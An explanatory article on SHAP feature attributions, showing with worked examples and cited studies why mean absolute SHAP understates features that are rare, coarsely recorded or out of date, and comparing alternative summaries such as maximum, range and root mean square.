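# Why SHAP feature importance can understate real features that are recorded as sparse, discrete or out of date

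## What mean absolute SHAP measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its input features. Mean absolute SHAP is the average size of a feature's share over many predictions, and researchers widely read it as the feature's importance. In *Gated Multimodal Learning for Interpretable Property Energy Performance Prediction*, Bai, Tsion and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the official energy ratings of homes in Westminster, London. They found that solar panels had almost no importance by this measure, although the official rating formula includes the share of the roof that panels cover. Whether the low score is wrong depends on what mean absolute SHAP measures.

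The data for a model of this kind form a table in which each row is one case, here a home, and each column is a feature, such as floor area, building age or type of heating fuel. A model is a function *f* that takes the feature values of one row and returns a number, its prediction. Training adjusts the function until its predictions are close to the known outcomes in a set of example rows. A linear model is simple enough to read directly because each feature has a single coefficient. Neural networks and models made of hundreds of decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a number) do not have a single coefficient for each feature, and SHAP supplies a substitute.

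### Sharing out one prediction

The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in the early 1950s for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Write *v(S)* for the profit when the set *S* of employees turns up. Employee *i* then adds *v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)* to that set, and the amount varies with *S*: a second electrician may add less than the first. Shapley's rule averages over this variation. Imagine the employees arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much the profit rises at the moment *i* walks in. The mean of those rises is the Shapley value of *i*. For a set *N* of *d* employees,

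$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where |*S*| is the number of people in *S*, and the fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

The SHAP value comes from the same formula, with features in place of employees and a prediction in place of the profit. It is one feature's share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only SHAP has both of two properties. First, the shares add up to that difference. Second, if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, whichever other features are included, that feature's share never falls. The proof also uses a third condition,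 on missing inputs, which is close to a technicality.

For a model, *v(S)* should be the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. Most models need a value for every feature, so the absent features are usually given values from other rows, called the background data. SHAP does this with each background row in turn and averages the resulting predictions.

A made-up model rates homes using two yes-or-no features, insulated walls and a heat pump. It predicts 50 points for a home with neither, 60 for insulation alone, 56 for a heat pump alone and 74 for both, so having both adds 8 points more than the two separate gains combined. The background data are ten homes, of which five have neither feature, two have insulation alone, one has a heat pump alone and two have both. The average prediction for these homes is 57.4.

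The model predicts 74 for a home with both wall insulation and a heat pump. If only the insulation is known, SHAP fills in the heat pump from the background data, where 30% of homes have one, so the average prediction is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 74 = 64.2. If only the heat pump is known, SHAP fills in the insulation, which 40% of background homes have, and the average is 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 74 = 63.2. A feature's SHAP value is its mean contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding insulation first raises the prediction by 6.8 points, from the overall average of 57.4 to 64.2. Adding it second raises the prediction by 10.8 points, from 63.2 to 74. The SHAP value of insulation is therefore 8.8 points, and that of the heat pump is (5.8 + 9.8) / 2 = 7.8. The two values add up to 16.6, the difference between the average prediction and this home's 74.

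### Two ways to leave a feature out

That calculation took the stand-in values for the heat pump from all ten homes, including those without insulated walls. One could instead take them only from homes that resemble the one being explained. Four of the ten homes have insulated walls, and two of those four have a heat pump, so the average prediction with only the walls known becomes 67 instead of 64.2. With only the heat pump known, it becomes 68. The shares are then 7.8 for insulation and 8.8 for the heat pump. They still add up to 16.6, but the heat pump now has the larger share instead of insulation.

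Drawing from the whole dataset gives the interventional (or marginal) version of SHAP, and drawing from similar rows gives the observational (or conditional) one:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known values in the row being explained, $X$ for a random background row, $\bar S$ for the absent features and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent. The survey concludes that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices, which authors should report.

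Researchers have argued over which version is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the observational version and used the interventional version as an approximation, because conditional averages are hard to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues instead that the interventional version is the right definition. Its simplest example has two features that always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns the first feature and ignores the second. For a row where both are 1, the observational version gives each feature ¼, so half the credit goes to a feature the model never uses. The interventional version gives ½ to the first and 0 to the second.

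Chen and colleagues see a use for both observational and interventional SHAP values. Observational values can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated columns, which may be what an auditor wants to know. Interventional values describe the function itself, but computing them means running the model on combinations that no real row contains, such as a body weight paired with an impossible body mass index. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports that the interventional version is more common in practice, largely because it is much easier to sample from. From here on, "SHAP value" means the interventional kind unless labelled observational.

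The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so software needs shortcuts. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, samples some of the sets and estimates the SHAP values by weighted linear regression. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presented TreeSHAP, which uses the branching structure of tree models to compute the values quickly and without sampling. Users should know which version of TreeSHAP they are running. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), it defaults to the interventional version when the user supplies background data. The SHAP documentation also describes an option that needs no background data and approximates observational values from counts of the training rows that went down each branch.

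### From single predictions to a bar chart

A SHAP value belongs to one feature in one row. For a score that covers the feature as a whole, analysts compute its SHAP value in many rows, drop the signs and take the mean:

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|.$$

For the ten made-up homes, the ingredients are these:

| Home has | Number of homes | Prediction | SHAP value of insulation | SHAP value of heat pump |
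|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 50 | −4.8 | −2.6 |
| Insulation only | 2 | 60 | +6.4 | −3.8 |
| Heat pump only | 1 | 56 | −6.4 | +5.0 |
| Both | 2 | 74 | +8.8 | +7.8 |

A home without insulation still has a SHAP value for insulation, because the lack of it pulls the prediction below the average. Mean absolute SHAP ignores the signs of the values and averages their sizes. Weighting each line of the table by its number of homes gives 6.08 points for insulation and 4.12 for the heat pump. If the signs were kept, both columns would average to exactly zero, as they always do when the same rows serve as background data and as the rows being explained.

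SHAP's *bar plot* draws each of these averages as a bar. Here the bars would be 6.08 long for insulation and 4.12 for the heat pump, in rating points, the unit of the model's output. Across these ten homes, SHAP attributes to insulation a mean shift of about six points, up or down, from the average prediction. The chart doesn't show the direction of the shifts or how they are distributed, so a modest shift in every home and a huge shift in a few can produce the same bar. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* shows both by drawing a dot for every row.

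Many scientists rank features by mean absolute SHAP, interpret those with high scores and discard those with low scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that this practice spread without any theoretical guarantee.

### The additive case

For one family of models the score is easy to work out by hand. In an additive model the prediction is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature,

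$$f(x)=b+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_d(x_d),$$

with nothing extra for combinations. Each $g_i$ can be a straight line, a curve or a set of steps.

Consider what happens when feature *i* joins a set *S* of known features. The features already in *S* contribute the same amount before and after, since their values are fixed. The features that remain absent contribute their background averages before and after. Only the term for *i* changes, from the background average of $g_i$ to its value in this row. The rise is therefore the same whichever features came first, and an average of identical numbers is that number:

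$$\phi_i(x)=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr].$$

In words, a feature's SHAP value is its own contribution minus the average of that contribution.

In a linear model, where a feature contributes its coefficient β times its value, the feature's SHAP value is β times the difference between the value and its mean. Lundberg and Lee give this formula for independent features. The interventional version doesn't require independence, because the derivation doesn't depend on how features vary together. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, showed a related result for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. If a feature enters such a model additively, a plot of its SHAP values matches the feature's own effect curve, shifted by a constant.

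Taking the mean absolute value of the formula gives the score:

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}_i=\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\,g_i(X_i)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

In an additive model, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is the mean absolute deviation of its contribution. It therefore measures how much the contribution varies from row to row, not how strongly the prediction responds to the feature. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 points per square metre of floor area. For four homes of 60, 80, 100 and 120 square metres, the mean is 90 and the average distance from it is 20, so floor area scores 2 points. For a block of identical flats, floor area scores zero under the same model.

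Most models used in practice have interactions between features, so their SHAP values include part of the joint effects. This is why insulation's SHAP value was 8.8 points in a home with a heat pump and 6.4 in a home without one. In an additive model, the two values would be equal. The formula is approximate for models with interactions, and it is a poor approximation when the interactions are strong.

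### What the score depends on

The mean absolute SHAP score depends on the model, the rows used to calculate it, and the values recorded in those rows. True outcomes affect the score only through the model's training, because the formula for a SHAP value doesn't include a home's actual rating.

Mean absolute SHAP depends on the model, and two models can predict equally well yet use overlapping features differently. If floor area and number of rooms rise and fall together, one linear model may put all the weight on floor area while another splits it between the two. (Chen and colleagues describe this as a familiar problem with correlated features that predates SHAP.) The number of rooms then has a mean absolute SHAP value of zero in the first model and well above zero in the second, even though the homes are the same.

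The score depends on the choice of rows in two ways. First, the rows used as background data set the average from which SHAP measures, so changing them changes what the SHAP values explain. In an example from Chen and colleagues, when the background is older men, the SHAP values for an older man's predicted mortality explain how he differs from other older men. Second, the score is an average over a sample of rows. In the ten-home example, with the same model and background, averaging over only the five homes that have neither feature lowers insulation's score from 6.08 to 4.8, while averaging over only the two homes that have both raises it to 8.8.

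The dependence on recorded values is the easiest to overlook, because the chart names the real feature, such as insulation, while the model uses only the table's entry for it. Suppose one of the two homes with both features has a record from before its insulation was installed. The model then receives "heat pump only" and predicts 56 instead of 74. With the same background data as before, insulation gets a SHAP value of −6.4 in that home instead of +8.8. SHAP has divided the prediction correctly, but the record is wrong, and recalculating the SHAP values would not reveal the error.

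Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for the true features of an object and the inputs to the algorithm. Their argument requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs cause the output, and no assumptions about what causes what in the world. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that "interventional" refers to changing a number inside the computer. Setting the insulation column to 1, for example, does not insulate the house. The distinction can be ignored as long as the entries match the actual houses. When an entry is coarse or years old, the column's score may be a poor guide to the real feature, so a near-zero bar labelled "solar panels" is primarily a result about that column.

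## Sparse features, where a large effect is averaged away

When few rows carry a feature, its column can score close to zero even if every entry is correct and the model responds strongly to the feature. For an additive model, a short derivation gives the exact size of the effect.

### The score of a yes/no feature

Take a feature whose value is 1 where it is present and 0 where it is absent. Its prevalence, *p*, is the share of rows with a 1. Its effect size, β, is the number of points by which the prediction moves when the feature goes from absent to present. The feature then contributes β points in a share *p* of the rows and nothing in the others, so its average contribution is β*p*. Subtracting this average from the contribution in each row gives the SHAP values:

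$$\phi=\begin{cases}\beta(1-p) & \text{where the feature is present,}\\ -\beta p & \text{where it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

This is the formula that Lundberg and Lee give for linear models, applied to a column of zeros and ones. To get the score, drop the signs and weight each value by its share of the rows (if the feature lowers predictions, β stands for the size of the drop):

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}=p\cdot\beta(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot\beta p=2\beta p(1-p).$$

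When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the score is close to 2β*p* and almost proportional to prevalence. If half as many homes have the feature, the score nearly halves, even though having the feature changes the model's prediction by the same amount as before.

Suppose a home rating model adds 15 points for solar panels, which 1% of homes have, and 2 points for thick loft insulation, which half of homes have. The SHAP value for panels is +14.85 in homes with them and −0.15 in homes without them, so its mean absolute value across all homes is 0.30. The SHAP value for loft insulation is +1 in homes with it and −1 in homes without it, so its mean absolute value is 1.00. On a bar chart, loft insulation's bar is more than three times as long as the one for panels, even though panels change a prediction by seven and a half times as much. For the bars to match, about 3.5% of homes would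 need panels, or panels would have to add about 50 points.

The next table keeps the effect at 15 points and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Mean absolute SHAP | Root mean square of SHAP | Mean absolute SHAP over rows with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 4.50 | 13.50 |
| 5% | 1.43 | 3.27 | 14.25 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 1.49 | 14.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.47 | 14.99 |

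A 0.6-point effect in half the homes also scores 0.30. So does a 15-point feature that 99% of homes have, because the formula is symmetrical and almost every home is then close to the average.

The third column uses a different way of averaging. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, name the mean absolute value and the mean squared value as the two most common ways to turn SHAP values into a global score. Taking the square root of the mean square brings it back to rating points without changing the ranking. For a yes/no feature the result is

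$$\text{root mean square}=\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is the standard deviation of the feature's contribution. Squaring gives large values more weight, so this score falls only with the square root of prevalence. In the example it puts solar panels first, at 1.49 against 1.00 for loft insulation. So two equally conventional summaries of the same SHAP values can disagree about which feature matters more. The root mean square only postpones the problem, though: once fewer than about 0.45% of homes have panels, they fall behind loft insulation on this score as well.

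The shrinkage comes from measuring each row against the average and then averaging again, not from Shapley's rule for sharing credit, and other methods do the same. RuleFit, an older technique, builds a linear model out of yes/no rules such as "built before 1930 and heated by oil". *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) gives a rule's importance for one row as the size of its coefficient times the distance between the rule's value (0 or 1) and the rule's mean. The average over all rows is again 2β*p*(1 − *p*). This formula holds only roughly for models with interactions, where some average effect replaces β.

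### Quantities that are mostly zero

Many sparse columns hold amounts instead of yes/no answers. For example, the share of a roof that solar panels cover is zero for most homes and at least a few per cent for the rest. Let *p* now be the share of rows with a non-zero amount and *m* the mean of those non-zero amounts, and suppose the model adds β points per unit. The mean over all rows is *pm*, so a row with amount *x* has the SHAP value β(*x* − *pm*).

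Distances above a mean and distances below it always balance, so the mean absolute value is twice the part that lies below. If every non-zero amount is larger than *pm*, only the zero rows lie below. They make up a share 1 − *p* of the data, and each falls short by β*pm*. Hence

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}=2(\beta m)\,p(1-p).$$

The result has the same form as before, with β*m*, the average effect among non-zero rows, in place of β. The condition is easy to meet when *p* is small, because *pm* is then a small fraction of a typical non-zero amount. If a few amounts fall below *pm*, the score rises a little, but it cannot exceed 2(β*m*)*p*.

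In a hypothetical set of 1,000 homes, ten have panels. The panels cover 10% of the roof in five of those homes and 50% in the other five, and the model adds half a point for each percentage point covered. The panels therefore add 5 points in five homes and 25 in the other five, an average of 15 across the ten. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.30, the same as if all ten homes had received 15 points, so it is unaffected by how unequal the non-zero amounts are. The root mean square is 1.80, compared with 1.49 if all ten had received 15 points.

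Effects in opposite directions reduce the score further. If the feature adds 15 points in half of the rows where it is non-zero and subtracts 15 in the other half, its average contribution is zero. The rows where it is zero then have SHAP values of zero, and the score at 1% prevalence is 0.15 instead of 0.30.

### How SHAP's authors met the problem

Lundberg and colleagues, who developed SHAP, described this weakness in the same paper that promoted the score, *Explainable AI for Trees* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020). One of its datasets came from a US health survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974 and followed them until 1992. It covered 14,407 people with 79 features each, and 4,785 of them had a recorded death before 1992. The team trained a boosted-tree model to predict the risk of death and calculated SHAP values for every person.

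Age had the highest mean absolute SHAP value and sex the second highest. The model predicted a log death rate about 0.6 higher for men than for women, which is about the effect of being seven years older. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, the formula for yes/no features gives sex a score of about 0.3. An abnormal blood test result that had the same effect but occurred in 1% of people would score about 0.012.

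In the mortality data, high blood protein had a short bar in the chart of average importance, but it greatly raised the predicted risk for some individuals. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, the announcement of the paper by the University of Washington's Allen School, also gives blood protein as its example of a rare factor with a large effect. Several other medical measurements had the same pattern, and their rare large effects always raised the risk. The team's explanation is that an out-of-range measurement can be a sign of many ways of dying early, while few things make a person live abnormally long.

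Lundberg and colleagues attributed this to the use of a single number that mixes the magnitude of an effect with its prevalence, and they proposed the beeswarm plot as a remedy. In that plot, high blood protein appears as a thin tail of dots extending far to the right, so a reader can see both how large the effect can be and how few people it concerns. The same paper still recommends averaged SHAP values as a global measure. In its experiments, they identified the features that mattered more accurately than two established alternatives, the gain in accuracy at a tree's splits and the loss of accuracy after shuffling a column.

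In a second experiment in the paper, the same dilution affected the average error of a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. Two-thirds of the way through the data, the team deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a programming mistake. The fault was not visible in the model's average error, because only a small fraction of procedures took place in those two rooms. When the team used SHAP to divide the error among the features and plotted the room 6 column's share over time, the start of the fault was obvious.

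The developers of SHAP repeat the warning in the software's documentation. By default, the beeswarm plot sorts features by mean absolute value, and the developers note that this order favours broad average impact over rare but large impacts. They suggest sorting by maximum absolute value to find features that matter greatly for individual people. The plot also shows only ten features by default, so in a model with 79 features, a rare factor with a large effect can rank too low to appear.

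### Four rankings instead of one

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, studied how model developers use the score and whether other summaries help them. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed ten developers, nine of whom had used SHAP, in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. Although the interviews were about explanation tools in general, all ten said they used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. The developers used these rankings to check whether a model looked credible, decide which features to study further and explain a model to colleagues. Some already knew that the average can hide a feature that is rare but influential when present.

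The researchers then compared mean absolute SHAP with three other statistics:

- **Range:** the highest SHAP value of a feature minus its lowest.
- **Typical range:** the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which leaves out the extremes.
- **Frequency in the top three:** the share of rows in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute SHAP values.

They applied all four to two models. The first used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss came eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain came third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute value (0.43 against 0.73) but reached the top three for 34%. A sparse feature such as capital gain can therefore still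 score high if its effect is large enough, but the score then gives a misleading idea of how widely the feature applies.

The second model used the health survey that Lundberg and colleagues analysed. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. Okeson and colleagues infer that the white cell count matters for a sizeable group of people, while outliers may explain the red cell count's large range.

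Seven of the ten developers returned for a second interview of about an hour. They first saw the usual ranking with a beeswarm plot and a scatter plot for each feature, then the same plots with all four rankings. Five of the seven looked for features on which the rankings disagreed, either to learn something new about the model or to start debugging it. One traced capital gain's high rank to outliers. Another looked at diastolic blood pressure because of the frequency ranking and found a group of patients with readings below 20, which are hardly possible in a living patient and probably reflect missing or mistyped values.

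After seeing the extra rankings, developers who had confidently explained the model began to doubt their explanations, and one no longer knew which chart to trust. Okeson and colleagues count this as a success because they had hoped to shake the developers' confidence in the simple ranking. The doubt was probably justified, since the first explanations had usually rested on three to five features. The beeswarm plot had been on the screen from the start but had not been enough to raise that doubt. Several developers also worried about time, and one said it would be easy to skip the additional charts under the deadlines common in industry.

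Seven experienced users and two datasets are a narrow basis for general claims. Everyone saw the single ranking first, so the developers' accounts may have changed partly because they were looking at the same model a second time. The interviews also didn't measure whether the later accounts were more accurate. The changes in ranking don't depend on the interviews, since anyone can reproduce them from the SHAP values. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, likewise found that the choice of summary matters for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it.

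Some researchers now routinely report several summaries of SHAP values. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score AI systems' answers, reports the mean absolute SHAP value alongside a correlation and a harmonic mean rank. To calculate the harmonic mean rank, the study ranks the features within each row by absolute SHAP value, then takes the harmonic mean of each feature's ranks. This average gives more weight to ranks near 1, so a rare feature gets some credit for the rows where it dominates. For example, a feature that ranks first in 1% of rows and fiftieth in the rest has an ordinary mean rank of 49.5 but a harmonic mean rank of about 34.

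### When the low score is the right answer

In an additive model, 2β*p*(1 − *p*) is still exactly the average amount by which predictions would move if someone replaced a feature's contribution with its average in every row. In the made-up model, replacing the contribution of solar panels this way moves the predictions for 99 homes in 100 by 0.15 points and the prediction for the other home by 14.85. Replacing the contribution of loft insulation moves every home's prediction by a full point. Someone who wants to know which column accounts for more of the movement in predictions across the whole housing stock should therefore rank loft insulation first.

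*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, which explains survival predictions for people with lung cancer, orders features by mean absolute SHAP and describes the result as their overall importance across the cohort. That description is fair with the qualification "across the cohort", but a reader who overlooks it could wrongly conclude that a feature near the bottom makes little difference to any patient.

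Epidemiologists separate these two questions routinely. One measure, the relative risk *R*, compares the risk of people exposed to some factor with the risk of people who are not. Another, the population attributable fraction, is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. If the exposure is truly the cause and a proportion *p* of the population has it, the fraction is

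$$\frac{p(R-1)}{1+p(R-1)}.$$

An exposure that multiplies a person's risk by ten but affects one person in a thousand accounts for about 0.9% of cases. One that raises risk by 50% but affects 40% of people accounts for about 17%. A health ministry that wants to prevent as many cases as possible should start with the second, while a doctor whose patient has the first should take it very seriously. The increase in a person's risk and the share of cases (the attributable fraction) are both valid measures, and a low attributable fraction does not show that an exposure is harmless.

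Mean absolute SHAP resembles the attributable fraction in that both fall almost in proportion as the feature or exposure becomes rarer. They differ when it is very common. An exposure that nearly everyone has can account for a large share of all cases, but a feature present in nearly every row scores close to zero because it hardly distinguishes one prediction from another. The attributable fraction also concerns real cases and assumes that the exposure is a known cause, while the SHAP score describes only how the model uses its columns.

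### What the alternatives get wrong

Some questions call for a summary other than the average SHAP score. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Quality Engineering in Manufacturing*, a paper in *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021*, edited by Schäfer and Quint (2021), gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 factory products with two measurements, A and B, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Products with A below 0.8 fail the final check about 20% of the time, and products with B above 0.99 fail about 98% of the time. In the paper's tree model, trained on such data, the average SHAP score is 0.87 for A and 0.03 for B.

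For an engineer, though, B is the useful measurement. Rejecting products with B above 0.99 would remove about 1% of production, nearly all of it faulty, whereas rejecting those with A below 0.8 would remove 80%, most of it sound. Ranking the features by maximum SHAP value puts B (7.59) above A (0.71).

The paper then tests its measures on a year of quality records from the German manufacturer SICK, with about 100 test parameters as features. Two parameters stood out because products with extreme values almost always failed. Ranking by average SHAP put one of them fourth and the other outside the top ten, while ranking by maximum SHAP put them first and second. This evidence is favourable but modest, because the researchers themselves judged which parameters were most interesting, and the data included few failures for one of the two.

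Each of the alternatives has its own blind spot, as the made-up rating model shows:

| Summary of the SHAP values | Solar panels (15 points, 1% of homes) | Loft insulation (2 points, 50% of homes) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Root mean square | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| Maximum absolute value | 14.85 | 1.00 |
| Range | 15.00 | 2.00 |
| Typical range (5th to 95th percentile) | 0.00 | 2.00 |
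| Mean absolute value where present | 14.85 | 1.00 |

**The maximum** ignores prevalence. It is practically the same whether one home in a million has panels or one in a hundred, and a single typing error that leads to an extreme prediction can make it just as large. It also tends to grow as analysts explain more rows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme one. The manufacturing paper notes this sensitivity to outliers and suggests using a high quantile instead. For a rare feature, the result can depend heavily on which quantile is chosen. The 95th percentile of the solar panel values, for example, is −0.15, because 99% of homes have no panels.

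**The range** has the same weakness at both ends. In the SICK data, it ranked a product identifier first, although that column was roughly a count of the products and useless for prediction. (Average SHAP also ranked it first, so the fault was not unique to the range.) Okeson and colleagues designed the typical range to resist outliers, but it discards too much for features as sparse as the panels. In an additive model, any yes/no feature present in fewer than 5% of rows has a typical range of exactly zero, however large its effect.

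**The mean where the feature is present** comes closest to measuring what people usually mean by a rare but strong feature. It covers only the affected cases, so it can differ sharply from the overall average. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports a related contrast from a test in which the researchers regrouped a column for race and retrained the classifier. When they reduced the column to Asian people versus everyone else, the average SHAP value of race fell across the whole dataset but rose among the few people for whom race was the most important feature. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know about those people, but the overall average would suggest that race had become less important.

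The mean where present ignores prevalence, so a feature that occurs in three rows can top the list on the evidence of those three rows alone. It also works only for features that can be present or absent, such as solar panels and diagnoses, and not for floor area or age. Finally, it equals β(1 − *p*) rather than the effect size β, so it understates the effects of common features most. In the table, panels appear almost fifteen times as strong as loft insulation, when the true ratio is 7.5.

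In an additive model, subtracting the mean SHAP value of the rows without the feature from the mean of the rows with it removes that last distortion, because the difference is β(1 − *p*) + β*p* = β. For a yes/no feature, an analyst can therefore print the effect and the prevalence beside each bar, such as 15 points in 1% of homes for solar panels and 2 points in 50% for loft insulation. Readers can calculate every figure in the table from those two numbers, but they can't recover either number from the bar alone.

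## Discrete features, and whether coarse levels lower the score

Records often reduce a measured quantity to a few levels. For example, a survey may describe wall insulation as poor, average or good instead of giving its thickness in millimetres. This discards information, but whether it also makes the feature look less important depends mainly on where the levels begin and end, and much less on how many there are.

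### One quantity cut into two levels

If a feature *X* follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outcome rises by one point for each unit of *X*, a fitted linear model has a slope of 1. Because *X* has a mean of zero, its SHAP value in each row equals *X*. Mean absolute SHAP is therefore the average distance of *X* from zero, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80.

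Suppose the record shows only whether *X* is above or below its median, and someone retrains the model on that column. At best, the new model predicts the average outcome of each half, +0.80 for the upper and −0.80 for the lower. Every SHAP value then has a size of 0.80, so the score is still 0.80. But the coarse column predicts the outcome less well, because it explains only 64% of the variance that *X* explained.

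The cut can also fall elsewhere, at some value *c*. Write *h(c)* for the height of the bell curve at the cut and *p* for the share of rows above it. The mean of *X* is *h(c)/p* above the cut and −*h(c)*/(1 − *p*) below it. Weighting the size of each mean by its share of the rows gives

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}=p\cdot\frac{h(c)}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{h(c)}{1-p}=2h(c),\qquad h(c)=\frac{e^{-c^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

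The score is twice the normal density at the cut. (The formula for yes/no features, 2β*p*(1 − *p*), gives the same result, with the gap between the two means as β.)

| Cut, in standard deviations above the mean | Rows above the cut | Gap between the levels | Mean absolute SHAP | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 50% | 1.60 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.65 | 0.70 | 58% |
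| 1 | 16% | 1.81 | 0.48 | 44% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.43 | 0.11 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.29 | 0.01 | 1.5% |

Every column in this table has two levels, yet the scores range from 0.80 down to 0.01. Adding a level doesn't necessarily raise the score. Cutting *X* at both −1 and +1 gives a three-level column that keeps 74% of the explained variance, more than the median cut does, but scores only 0.48. On a bar chart, it would look much less important than the median-cut column, although it predicts better.

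### Why some cuts cost nothing

The same reasoning works for any additive model. Let *G* be the feature's contribution in a row minus its average contribution, so that the original score is the mean of |*G*|. After coarsening, a refitted model can give all the rows in one level only a single contribution, the average for that level. If *B* runs over the levels, the new score satisfies

$$\sum_B P(B)\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[G\mid B]\bigr|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}|G|.$$

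The absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values, so coarsening can't raise the score. It lowers the score only when positive and negative values of *G* share a level and partly cancel. If every level lies wholly on one side of the average, the score stays the same.

The median cut does not lower the score, because it separates the positive values of *X* from the negative ones. A cut at two standard deviations puts almost all the positive values in the same level as the negative ones. With cuts at −1 and +1, the middle level holds 68% of the rows, and their values average to zero. The score falls when a level that holds many rows mixes high and low values, and an uneven split usually produces such a level.

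In the earlier made-up set of 1,000 homes, solar panels covered 10% of the roof in five homes and 50% in another five, and their score was 0.30. Recording only whether a home has panels leaves the score at 0.30, because all ten homes with panels are above the average contribution and the rest are below it. Recording only whether panels cover at least a quarter of the roof lowers the score to 0.25, because five of the homes with panels now share a level with the homes that have none. Most of the shortfall was there before the coarsening, because panels are rare.

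The root mean square of the SHAP values is more sensitive to lost detail. For *X* it falls from 1.00 to 0.80 at the median cut, because its square equals the explained variance in this example. An analyst would learn more about the loss from coarsening from the root mean square, or from the model's accuracy, than from mean absolute SHAP.

### Interactions, proxies and poor fits

The result about one-sided levels assumes an additive model. If features interact, a feature's SHAP value can change sign at different values of the feature in different rows. For example, age might start to raise predicted risk at 50 for smokers and at 65 for everyone else, so no single age cutoff would separate positive from negative SHAP values in both groups.

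Cutting *X* at its median did not lower its score when *X* was the only feature, but it can when the data include a correlated feature. Suppose the outcome still equals *X*, and the data also include a proxy, another standard normal column whose correlation with *X* is 0.9. While the model has the exact value of *X*, the proxy adds no information and scores zero. After the median cut, the best linear model recovers some of the lost detail from the proxy, so the coarse column's score drops from 0.80 to 0.31 and the proxy's rises from zero to 0.54.

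Coarsening can even raise the score if the original model fitted badly. If the outcome is *X* squared, it is high at both extremes of *X*, so a straight line fitted to the data has a slope of zero and *X* scores zero. A model with a separate prediction for each of three levels, cut at −1 and +1, gives *X* a score of 0.97. The true curve gives the same score because it crosses its average at −1 and +1.

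The inequality also assumes a model retrained on the coarse column. If rounded values go into a model trained on exact ones, the feature's score depends on which number represents each level. In the first example, using −2 and +2 for the two halves would raise the score of *X* from 0.80 to 2.

### Binned ages in real data

Two recent studies measured the effect of grouping exact ages into bands. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* used 2018 US census data for Virginia. Boosted-tree models built with XGBoost predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, from 46,144 records with eight features, and whether a person has public health insurance, from 25,524 records with 16 features. The researchers divided age into bands of equal width or bands with roughly equal numbers of people, and they grouped race in several ways.

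In one set of experiments, the researchers retrained the model on each new version of the data. On the income data, age had a lower average importance when it was divided into fewer bands. In the rankings for individual people, age moved by as much as 20 places, and it often fell three to five places where it had been the most important feature. The drop in average importance fits the inequality, since wide bands are more likely to mix positive and negative contributions. The retrained trees may also have shifted credit to other columns that vary with age, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

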